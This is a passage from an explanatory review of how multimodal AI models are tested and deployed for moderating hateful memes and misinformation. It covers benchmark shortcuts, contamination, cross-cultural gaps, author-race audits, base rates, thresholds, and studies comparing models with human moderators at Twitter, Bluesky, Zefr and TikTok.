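| MMFakeBench, automatic vote | 4% | 80% | 16% | 83% |

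According to the human labels, one part is enough for about a quarter of the items in each set. The automatic labels are less reliable than they look, since calling every item balanced would agree with people 75% and 74% of the time on the two sets. Each measure used alone agreed with people less often than that on both sets. Replacing one of the underlying detectors lowered the vote's agreement on MMFakeBench from 83% to as little as 60%.

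Modality benefit also has a design flaw. Subtracting one formula from the other gives φ_image − φ_text = V(image) − V(text), so the combined detector's answer cancels out. An item therefore counts as balanced both when each part is enough by itself and when neither is.

The human estimate of a quarter may be too low for trained detectors, which can pick up traces that people miss, such as the texture of AI-generated pictures. Items that can be judged from the text or the image alone still belong in a test, because platforms want to catch them too. But they don't show whether a model can combine text and image, so testers should separately report the score on items that need both.

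### Swapping one part

A tester can also replace the image or the text instead of deleting it, so that the model still gets a complete post. Hateful Memes does this with its benign confounders.

Swaps are most informative when the tester scores them in pairs. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of memes, and the two memes in each pair have the same caption but only one is hateful. A model that uses only the captions would have an accuracy of 0.50 but get no pair entirely right. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 could get anywhere from 60 to 80 pairs entirely right, depending on whether its 40 errors fall in different pairs or the same ones.

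Making such pairs by hand is slow. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* prompts a model to identify whether a meme's hate comes from the image, the text or both, and then to propose a harmless replacement for one of them. The purpose was to clean up hateful memes, but a tester could use similar prompts to draft pairs for people to check.

### Testing on a set built differently

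A model may have learned how one dataset was made, as the detectors in Sharma and Patil's misinformation experiments apparently did. Xiao and colleagues checked for this by running existing detectors on 2,160 posts, half of them misleading, from their own dataset.

| Detector | Training set | Accuracy | Genuine posts right | Misleading posts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENs | NewsCLIPpings | 0.526 | 0.584 | 0.467 |
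| Mocheg | Mocheg | 0.517 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
| HAMMER | DGM4 | 0.572 | 0.782 | 0.361 |
| Sniffer (fine-tuned MLLM) | NewsCLIPpings | 0.561 | 0.710 | 0.411 |
| LEMMA, using GPT-4o | None | 0.773 | 0.639 | 0.908 |
| XFacta's own method, using GPT-4o and search | None | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

The four trained detectors did little better than guessing, perhaps partly because they learned a different task. For example, the misleading posts in NewsCLIPpings are all mismatches between image and text, while XFacta also includes false claims and manipulated images. Scores for each type of misinformation would show how much this difference matters.

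A model might also do well on XFacta by recognising newsroom prose, since the genuine posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. XFacta matches these to the misleading posts by topic and by how the images look, but not by writing style. Its method also reached an accuracy of 0.892 on 1,200 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on newsroom style, although its search may have found other sites' fact-checks of the same claims.

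The best second set contains posts from a different source, labelled using the same definition, so a change of definition can't explain a drop in the score.

### Testing on newer posts

A model may also have memorized test items during training, as the VeriTaS results suggested. Testers usually check for this contamination by comparing the model's scores on older items with its scores on items published after its training data ends.

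Yang and colleagues tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025, and all seven did worse on the newer claims. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.49, which is about the level of guessing, and its share of "unknown" answers rose from 8% to 29%. The macro-F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the more recent models, fell less, from 0.73 to 0.64.

Newer claims could also be harder for other reasons. If memory explains the drop, each model's score should fall around its own cutoff date, so it helps to test models with different cutoffs on the same claims. Cutoff dates are uncertain, though. Xiao and colleagues put GPT-4o's at October 2023, while *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) puts it at June 2024, so a tester should leave a gap of several months around the reported cutoff.

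A good score on new items rules out memorisation but not other shortcuts. *Debate-to-Detect* tests GPT-4o zero-shot on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, of which 342 were real. Its accuracy was 0.745, compared with 0.574 for always answering "real". GPT-4o can't have memorised these items, but it may have recognised rumours by their style.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses the same set of claims to measure leaks from memory and leaks from pages written after the claim, and concludes that each needs its own remedy. It also raises the possibility that good evidence often doesn't exist yet when a false claim starts to spread. If so, no system restricted to the evidence available at the time could do well, however good its reasoning.

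### Reading the errors and the reasons

The checks so far show that something is wrong, but often not what. For that, somebody has to read the answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), researchers read the justifications that four older models gave for their labels on 500 memes from Hateful Memes. The models were LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study describes five types of error:

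| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt changes the reasoning | LLaVA called a Holocaust joke hateful under one prompt, citing the Nazi soldiers in the picture. Under the other, it saw only an old photograph of people |
| Right label, wrong reason | GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children but objected to a neutral phrase and ignored the words "is this a shooting range" |
| Missing the context | The models took a cruel joke about a child with cancer as harmless humour |
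| Reacting to a keyword | LLaVA and Claude flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish" |
| Missing coded hate | Qwen recognised a border agent and likely immigrants above the words "family trip in Mexico", but not the mockery |

Errors are hardest to find when the model gives the right label for the wrong reason, because the answer still counts as correct when accuracy is measured. In another example, LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that wasn't in it.

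The study doesn't count how often each error occurred, so it can't show which matters most or whether newer models make fewer of them. To get a rate, a tester could take a random sample of correct answers and have people judge whether the model's reason for each one identifies what makes the post hateful.

A tester can often check whether a model's stated reason produced its label by changing the detail it cites. If the model stops flagging a harmless meme when "Jewish" is changed to "Canadian", the word "Jewish" probably caused the false alarm.

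Reading through a model's errors can also reveal problems with the reference labels. Some of the XFacta posts that were labeled genuine but that GPT-4o flagged as misinformation used pictures of unrelated events. The researchers didn't consider these posts misinformation because nobody meant to mislead, yet they welcomed the model's strictness. A platform would have to decide whether it wants such posts flagged.

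### Memes from other cultures

A model that understands the posts in one test may still fail on posts from elsewhere, as Gemini-3 did on Chinese memes in M3. Wang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose MLLMs on existing meme datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The table gives zero-shot macro-F1 for four of the models with English instructions, and how much the average changed when the instructions were in the meme's language.

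| Model | Arabic | Bengali | English | German | Italian | Spanish | Change with native instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.03 |

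The other three models were InstructBLIP and two versions of CogVLM2. With native instructions, the two CogVLM2 averages fell by 0.18 and 0.20, while InstructBLIP's average rose by 0.07 from a very low 0.31.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards Western norms. These scores are weak evidence for that, since only Qwen did best in English, while Gemini did best in Arabic and the other two in Italian.

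The gaps between languages are also hard to interpret because each set has its own kind of meme and its own definition of hate. The Spanish set has three labels instead of two, which makes a high score harder to reach. The published error rates and scores are consistent with test sets of only 19 German memes and 100 Italian ones, so the German scores mean very little.

Gemini's macro-F1 was similar in Bengali (0.61) and English (0.65), but it made different kinds of errors. It missed 70% of the hateful Bengali memes and 52% of the hateful English ones, and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless Bengali memes and 22% of the harmless English ones. A platform that relied on it for moderation would leave up a larger share of hateful memes in Bengali and remove a larger share of harmless ones in English.

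Translating the captions doesn't solve the problem, since it generally lowered the models' scores. Native speakers rated 50 translations for each language pair on a four-point scale, and the average for preserving meaning ranged from 2.89 for Spanish into English to 4.00 for German into English. Lost meaning may not be the only cause, because the words printed on the pictures stayed in the original language and the models received memes in two languages.

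Fine-tuned models were less dependable across languages. PromptHate, a meme classifier, did well on languages close to its training language, such as Spanish and Italian, and poorly on distant ones.

Using the same memes in every language removes one of these difficulties. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, Von Der Wense and Lauscher) did this with 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. The annotators came from different cultures, and their background significantly affected their labels, so even identical memes have no single correct label worldwide. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the memes came from English-language sources, so they lack the local jokes and symbols that a model is most likely to miss.

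### Varying the author at random

The meaning of a post can also depend on who wrote it. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves in a friendly way, while the same word from an outsider may be abuse. Davidson (2024), in *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, tested whether GPT-4o takes such context into account. (*Nature Human Behaviour* later published a version of the study.)

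Davidson used conjoint analysis, a method in which the researcher assembles each item from interchangeable parts and chooses every part at random. Suppose a tester creates 400 posts, choosing at random whether the author appears to be Black or white and whether the text contains a reclaimed slur or an ordinary insult. With 100 posts of each kind, a model might flag these numbers (the figures are invented):

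| | Black author | White author |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Ordinary insult | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| All posts | 70 of 200 (35%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

Posts were randomly assigned to authors, so the two groups of authors had the same mix of posts, and the 20-point difference must come from the author's apparent race. This is harder to conclude from real posts, because different authors also write different things. Researchers can use the method to vary many features at once and estimate the effect of each.

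The average effect can mislead, though. In this example, race makes a 40-point difference for slurs and none for insults, so the tester also has to look at the combinations.

Davidson found that GPT-4o used context much as human annotators did, taking the race of a post's author into account when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke a content policy. Prompting could make it more sensitive to context, but some demographic bias remained. Decisions varied less with context when identity cues came only from images or only from text.

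A related experiment suggests that models resemble people in more than their final answers. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that three models used more reasoning on the decisions that took people longer. People took longer and the models reasoned more when the important features were held constant, presumably because there was less to base a decision on.

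### Fair context or unequal treatment

People who think it is fair for a model to consider the author's race can argue that a slur's meaning depends partly on who says it, and that ignoring the speaker punishes the people the rule is supposed to protect. *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender queer dialect bias* starts from concerns that platforms too readily flag posts by transgender and non-binary people as toxic. Its test set builds on 109 templates for non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs, and gender-queer annotators judged the harm of each example given information about the speaker.

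Some systems ignore even the plain meaning of a sentence. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports a test on generated sentences, some of which used a slur while saying that a group "are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slurs as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

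The opposing view is that a platform should apply the same rule to the same words, whoever writes them. A model usually has to guess an author's race from a photograph, a name or a way of writing, and it will sometimes guess wrong. An abusive user could also use somebody else's photograph. Agreement with human annotators doesn't answer this objection, because the annotators may be biased too.

Much of the disagreement is about what the policy should be, which no test can settle. But once a platform has written its policy, a conjoint test can show whether the model follows it. If the policy permits reclaimed slurs, the poster's race may affect decisions about slurs, as in the invented example, but it should not affect decisions about ordinary insults or threats. If the policy bans slurs from everyone, race should not affect any decision.

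## What a test score means when violations are rare

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a platform, because violations are much rarer there than in the test sets. Half of the test memes in Hateful Memes are hateful, and a third of those in HarMeme are harmful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages.

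### The same model at different base rates

Suppose a model catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On a test with 500 posts of each kind, it flags 450 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones, so its precision is 450 / 475, or about 0.95.

If the same model screens a million posts with a base rate of 0.29%, 2,900 of them are hateful and 997,100 are harmless. The model correctly flags 2,610 posts and wrongly flags 49,855, so its precision is 2,610 / 52,465, or about 0.05. About 19 in 20 of its flags are now wrong, although it is no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

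For recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Half of the flags are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires f = rπ / (1 − π) = 0.9 × 0.0029 / 0.9971, or about 0.26%. The model could then wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 380, instead of one in 20. To reach a precision of 0.90, it could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400.

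| Base rate | Example | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hateful Memes test set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 90% |
| 35% | HarMeme test set | 0.91 | 0.90 | 48% |
| 2.7% | All violations in random Bluesky posts | 0.33 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 0.29% | Hateful tweets | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.26% |

Recall and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, so they are the same in every row. Accuracy even rises, from 0.925 on the balanced test to 0.950 on the million posts, although always answering "harmless" would score 0.997 on those posts.

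A small test can't show whether a model's false-positive rate is low enough. Hateful Memes has 500 harmless test memes, so a model with a rate of 0.26% would wrongly flag one or two of them. Even a model that flagged none could have a true rate of up to about 0.6%. With that rate and a recall of 0.90, its precision on the million posts would be only 0.30.

### Which harmless posts are in the test

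The calculation assumes that the model wrongly flags the same share of harmless posts on the platform as in the test. It may well flag a smaller share on the platform, because many harmless memes in Hateful Memes are near-copies of hateful ones, while most harmless posts on a platform are about everyday things like lunch or football.

Majumdar and colleagues collected four sets of about 1,000 Bluesky posts, with text and images, that show how much this matters. One is the random sample. The "moderated" set contains posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, and the "near-moderated" set contains unlabelled posts that closely resemble them. The "safe" set contains posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The table gives Gemini 3.5's results with the full policy. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

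| Set | Violations, by human label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | About 1.5% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | About 12% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | About two-thirds |
| Safe | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |

Gemini's false positive rate was about eight times as high on the near-moderated set as on the random set. A test made of borderline posts would therefore overstate how often the model flags ordinary posts. Even so, Gemini's precision was lower on the random set because so few of those posts were violations.

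Gemini, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 all scored an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts. That is the highest score in the table but the least informative, because flagging every post in that set would give 0.91. On the random posts, their scores ranged from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.60 for Gemini, so a platform choosing between them would learn much more from the random sample.

The near-moderated set is useful for finding violations the existing system misses. Bluesky had flagged none of these posts, and Gemini caught 87% of the violations among them. The random set has too few violations to estimate recall precisely: a measured recall of 0.67 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.48 and 0.81.

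### Thresholds and calibration

Choosing a threshold (the cut-off for flagging a post) is easier if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are violations.

Scores that are calibrated on a balanced test won't be calibrated on a platform. Suppose a post gets a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is hateful. The test had one hateful post for every harmless one, but the platform has one for every 344. The odds for a platform post with the same score are therefore 9 to 344, a probability of only 2.6%. For an even chance of being hateful, a post would need a score of about 0.997. (This assumes that the hateful posts on the platform resemble those in the test, and likewise the harmless ones.)

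Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, examined how useful such scores are in practice. They tested two "system one" models, Jev and Laya, which take written instructions as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of composing a reply. The name alludes to the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

Neither model received any images. For the Bluesky posts, Mazzoni and Failla had a small MLLM describe each picture and gave Jev and Laya the description. The choice of MLLM mattered, as using a different one raised Jev's recall from 0.73 to 0.82. They also pooled the four sets into 3,689 posts, 30% of them unsafe, so their results don't show how either model would do on random posts. (They do list separate scores for the four sets, but those are Majumdar and colleagues' results for other models.)

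The study shows that a model can get better at ranking posts while getting worse at labelling them. When Laya received five similar posts with their labels, its AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.723, but its accuracy fell from 0.622 to 0.505. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it caught 96% of the unsafe posts, but only 37% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. A higher threshold might have prevented much of the drop in accuracy.

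An operator can also use a model's confidence to decide which posts need a human reviewer. Given labelled examples, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.8 on 72% of the Bluesky posts, and about 94% of those answers were correct. Its accuracy on the rest was about 67%, so an operator could send those to a reviewer. Laya had a confidence of at least 0.8 on 19% of posts, and its accuracy on them was about 63%, slightly below its overall 66%. Its confidence therefore wouldn't help a platform choose which posts to review.

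Jev's 94% also warrants some caution, because leaving up every post in the random Bluesky sample would be right 97% of the time. Before letting a model decide the cases it is confident about without human review, an operator needs to know how many violations the model misses in those cases and how many harmless posts it removes.

### Weighing wrongful removals against missed harm

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing a hateful post is c times as bad as removing a harmless one, and a post has a probability p of being hateful. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × c, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is therefore better when

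p > 1 / (1 + c)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as missing a hateful one, the platform should remove posts that are more likely than not to be hateful. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should remove any post with more than a 9% probability of being hateful. In both cases, the probability has to be calibrated for the platform.

The next table shows the results of three thresholds on the million posts. The error rates for the low threshold come from the model in the first example, and those for the other two are invented. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each wrongful removal as 1.

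| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,900 | 0 | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.02% | 2,320 | 199 | **2,519** | 23,399 | 232,199 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.5% | 1,160 | 4,986 | 6,146 | **16,586** | 120,986 |
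| Low | 0.90 | 5% | 290 | 49,855 | 50,145 | 52,755 | **78,855** |

Each threshold is best under one of the three weightings. Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches 870 more hateful posts but removes 44,869 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 52 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If the two errors are equally bad, the low threshold is far worse than removing no posts.

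No test can determine the value of c. People who worry most about censorship will choose a lower value than people who worry most about violence. A platform can also vary c by type of harm, for example by setting it higher for death threats than for insults. If a flag is wrong, showing the post to fewer people does less damage than removing it, so a lower threshold may be acceptable when a flag only reduces a post's reach.

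False alarms do less harm when a person reviews flagged posts before they are removed, because each one takes up some of a reviewer's time instead of deleting somebody's post. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and checks 100 posts an hour, each check costs 20 cents. At a precision of 0.05, finding one hateful post takes about 20 checks and costs about $4. A model that is much too inaccurate to remove posts by itself may therefore still be good enough to choose which posts people review.

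### The Twitter audit

Tonneau and colleagues tested this idea on real tweets. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, and drew 45,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 540,000 in all. They chose part of each sample at random and part in a way that favoured tweets with more engagement (likes, replies and shares).

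Three native speakers labelled the text of each tweet under Twitter's hate speech rules. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. These shares add up to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that their authors had deleted, and 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the account. Other things being equal, hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. Scam tweets were 29 points more likely to disappear than other tweets.

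#### Poor at labelling, better at ranking

The researchers then tested whether software could find the hateful tweets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, used zero-shot, reached high recall only with very low precision, as expected when so few tweets are hateful. Of the older classifiers they tested, which give graded scores, Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, was the best in all eight languages. No threshold gave it both high precision and high recall. Many of its false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

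Tonneau and colleagues scored the ranking by average precision, which is the precision at each hateful tweet's position, averaged over all the hateful tweets. A random order would score about the base rate. Perspective API scored 0.11 in English, nearly 60 times the English base rate, but only 0.02 in Turkish, about four times the Turkish base rate.

About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with a base rate of 0.29%, the top 32,000 would include 1,450 hateful tweets, or one in 22. Automatically removing all 32,000 would be indefensible, but the ranking would still help moderators. Only one in 345 tweets is hateful overall, so a moderator reading from the top 32,000 would find about 16 times as many hateful tweets as one reading the same number at random.

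#### The simulation

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators review the top-ranked tweets. It ranks each tweet by

S = h × log(1 + e)

where h is the software's hate score and e is the tweet's engagement in its first ten minutes. Three moderators check each selected tweet, and each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. The simulation assumes that they recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before more people engage with it.

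The simulation used the number of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) reported for late 2023 and the assumption that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With that staff, the simulated system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. It achieved meaningful reductions in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

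The next table gives the cost of doing better as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Wages start from $20 an hour for English and are lower for the other languages.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | English only | All eight languages | Moderators, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 1.3% | 7.9% | 21,665 |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7,222 |
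| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 8.2% | 16.6% | 26,654 |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 8,885 |

The 1.3% of revenue for English is about $66 million a year, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 1.7%. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue.

#### Are resources the limit?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". Their figures support part of this, since Twitter could apparently have afforded enough moderators to prevent most engagement with hate in English, and also in German, where it would have cost about $21 million a year.

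But the cost is high largely because the software ranks tweets badly. With a perfect ranking, moderators would have to check only 180,000 tweets a day to review 80% of the hateful ones. At three reviewers per tweet, that would take 675 moderators instead of 26,654. Moderators in the simulation therefore spend nearly all their time on harmless tweets that the software ranked too high. Spending more on moderators can make up for poor software, but better software would achieve the same result much more cheaply, especially in languages such as Arabic and Turkish.

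The 80% target is also easier to meet than it sounds. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, so leaving them up doesn't affect the result. Only 11% of the hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the engagement. A platform could therefore meet the target while leaving most of its hateful tweets up. That may be sensible if almost nobody sees them, but it doesn't help someone who receives one as a reply.

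A more serious problem is that the simulation uses the same ten minutes of engagement to rank the tweets and to measure how much engagement moderation prevents. In practice, that engagement has already happened by the time the tweets are ranked, and moderators can prevent only later engagement. Early engagement probably predicts later engagement, but imperfectly, so the real benefit would be smaller than the simulated one.

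Assuming that moderators make no mistakes is also optimistic, given how often the trained annotators disagreed. The simulation doesn't count harmless tweets that moderators would wrongly remove, and the costs leave out management, training and software. On the other hand, three reviewers per tweet may be more than a platform needs. The ranking came from Perspective API because GPT-5.1 gave only yes/no answers. A current language model that gives graded scores might rank tweets better and reduce the cost.

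The audit covers text on one platform on one day in 2022. Moderators may need longer to understand a meme than a short tweet, and the software would have to rank pictures as well as words, so the costs for memes may differ.

### Base rates for memes and misinformation

Neither the Twitter sample nor the Bluesky sample gives a base rate for memes or misinformation. The Twitter annotators read only text. The Bluesky sample includes images, but its 2.7% rate covers all violations, including nudity and self-harm, and Majumdar and colleagues didn't label memes or misinformation separately.

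Test sets can't show how common violations are, because their makers choose the proportion of violating posts. Community Notes and fact-checks can't either, because they cover only the posts that somebody chose to check.

A platform can measure its own rate by labelling a random sample, but the sample has to be large. At a true rate of 0.29%, 10,000 posts would contain about 29 hateful ones, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.19% to 0.42%. Small labelling errors matter too, since wrongly calling 0.3% of harmless posts hateful would roughly double the estimated rate. Tonneau and colleagues guarded against such errors by having the lead researcher check every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

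For misinformation, the platform also has to decide whether to measure the rate among all posts or only among posts that make a factual claim, where it will be higher. Somebody has to investigate each claim to label it. For memes, the useful figure is the rate among the posts the model will check, which might be every image or only those that users report.

Until such figures are available, testers can report precision at several assumed base rates. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.68 on the HarMeme test set. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to 0.31 if 10% of memes were harmful and to 0.04 if 1% were.

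## Comparing models with human moderators and using them on platforms

Whether a model's error rates are acceptable depends partly on what a platform would use instead. In the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, for example, Gemini missed many violations among the random Bluesky posts, but far fewer than Bluesky's existing mix of software and human moderators did.

Comparing a model with people is harder than comparing two models, because people usually write the reference labels. People tested against their own labels get a perfect score. A fair comparison needs moderators who work at their normal speed, and a separate group who label the same posts without seeing the moderators' or the model's answers. The model should get the same policy and context as the moderators.

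### The Zefr study

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compares six MLLMs with professional reviewers on accuracy and cost. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services that keep advertisements away from videos advertisers don't want to appear beside.

The test has 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 for each of three categories. The categories are drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which advertisers such as alcohol brands need to avoid. None of them covers hate or misinformation. About 55% of the videos belong to the category they were tested for, and about a third are in English.

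Reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. The models got the same minute, with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini received the video itself, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames. The prompts asked yes/no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?", and a single yes put the video in the category.

The fifth column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall in each category.

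| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe videos wrongly flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | About 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | About 17% | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | About 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | About 20% | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | About 9% | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | About 7% | $419 |
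| Llama 3.2, 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | About 16% | $459 |

Flash-Lite came within 0.07 of the reviewers' F1 at about 3% of the cost. But F1 understates the difference between them, because Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about nine times as many safe videos. If only 5% of videos were risky and the error rates stayed the same, the reviewers' precision would be about 0.7 and Flash-Lite's about 0.2.

More expensive models weren't necessarily better. Adding pictures to the text didn't change GPT-4o's F1, though the pictures accounted for $381 of its $419 cost. But adding video raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.86 to 0.91.

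Many of the models' errors came from reacting to single words. All six classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". Levi and colleagues also found that the models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English.

#### How far to trust the human score

The reviewers' score of 0.98 is probably too high. It comes from a check in which a senior colleague looked at a sample of their work and corrected the mistakes. The study doesn't rule out that the colleague could see the original answers. If so, the score measures how often a second person approved a label, rather than how often two people would independently choose the same one.

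The reference labels also came from the reviewers. In one case, a reviewer missed that a video featured Dexter, a fictional serial killer, while all six models classified it under death and injury. The senior colleague corrected that label. Where nobody checked the reviewer's answer, a similar mistake would count against every model that got the video right.

The categories suit human reviewers too. Whether a video features alcohol is mostly a question of fact, so two careful people will usually agree. Trained annotators agree much less about hate speech, and moderators would probably score well below 0.98 when labeling it. The models might also do worse on hate speech, so the study can't show how large the gap between models and moderators would be.

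Zefr has a commercial interest in the subject, but it released the videos and labels, so other researchers can test newer models on them. Such tests are needed because all six models are now several generations old.

#### What the cost figures leave out

The human cost is review time multiplied by hourly pay, and the model costs are mostly charges for using the models. Neither includes the cost of building and supervising a system. A platform that keeps human moderators to check the model's flags will also save less than the difference between the human and model costs in the table.

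If the reviewers checked only the videos that Flash-Lite flagged, they would still watch about 60% of this test set, and the total cost would fall from $974 to about $610. If 5% of videos were risky, they would watch about 21% of all videos, and the cost would fall by about three-quarters. In both cases, they would not see the 5% of risky videos that the model did not flag.

### Ways to use a model on a platform

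A test should match the job that the platform gives the model.

| Design | What the test has to measure |
|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Wrongful removals and misses among the posts it decides |
| A cheap filter passes some posts to an MLLM | How many violations the filter discards |
| The model ranks posts and people decide | How many violations are among the posts that people have time to read |
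| The model handles appeals | Errors on disputed removals |

#### The model decides alone

Platforms that let a model decide alone often do so only when the model is confident. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that approves or blocks a post without human review if the model's confidence is above a threshold. The researchers' measure of success was the share of posts that skip review. Their new training method increased this share by 15.3% in an offline test for one of Tencent's video platforms.

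The share of decisions made automatically measures the labour saved. A model could increase this share just by becoming overconfident, so it means little without the error rates among those decisions.

In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues at TikTok (2026) describe a system that labels videos so that the platform can measure how common violations are and train its smaller moderation models. At the same label quality as human annotators, the system reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. The study doesn't cover hate.

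On sexually suggestive videos, the model's F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.63 when TikTok had it judge each of 17 rules separately instead of giving it the full guidelines at once. Letting it consult earlier cases, read longer definitions and zoom in on parts of a frame raised F1 to 0.77. Adding a fine-tuned classifier, which made the first prediction and passed only uncertain cases to the model, raised it to 0.81.

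Chen and colleagues estimate that a commercial multimodal language model costs 34% to 51% as much per video as a human annotator. In the Zefr study, Flash-Lite cost about 3% as much as a human annotator. Running a model on TikTok's own machines costs about 7% as much.

The published savings also seem to count the model's cost only for the videos it takes over from people. For sexually suggestive videos, commercial models are reported to save 13% to 18%, which is what remains of the 27% after subtracting the cost of running the model on only the videos it takes over. This calculation holds if something cheaper selects those videos. If the commercial model had to examine every video to find the ones it was confident about, it would cost more than the labour it saved.

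#### A cheap filter, then an MLLM

TikTok has also tested a design in which most videos never reach the MLLM. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones. It filters out 97.5% of videos and sends the rest to an MLLM with about seven billion parameters, which estimates the probability that each one breaks a rule. The whole system uses 1.5% of the computing power needed to run the MLLM on every video.

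The researchers tried the system on live traffic for 12 unnamed types of violation. The number of videos it acted on rose by 41% on average, and precision improved by 19%, so it caught more violations. These figures don't show how many it still missed.

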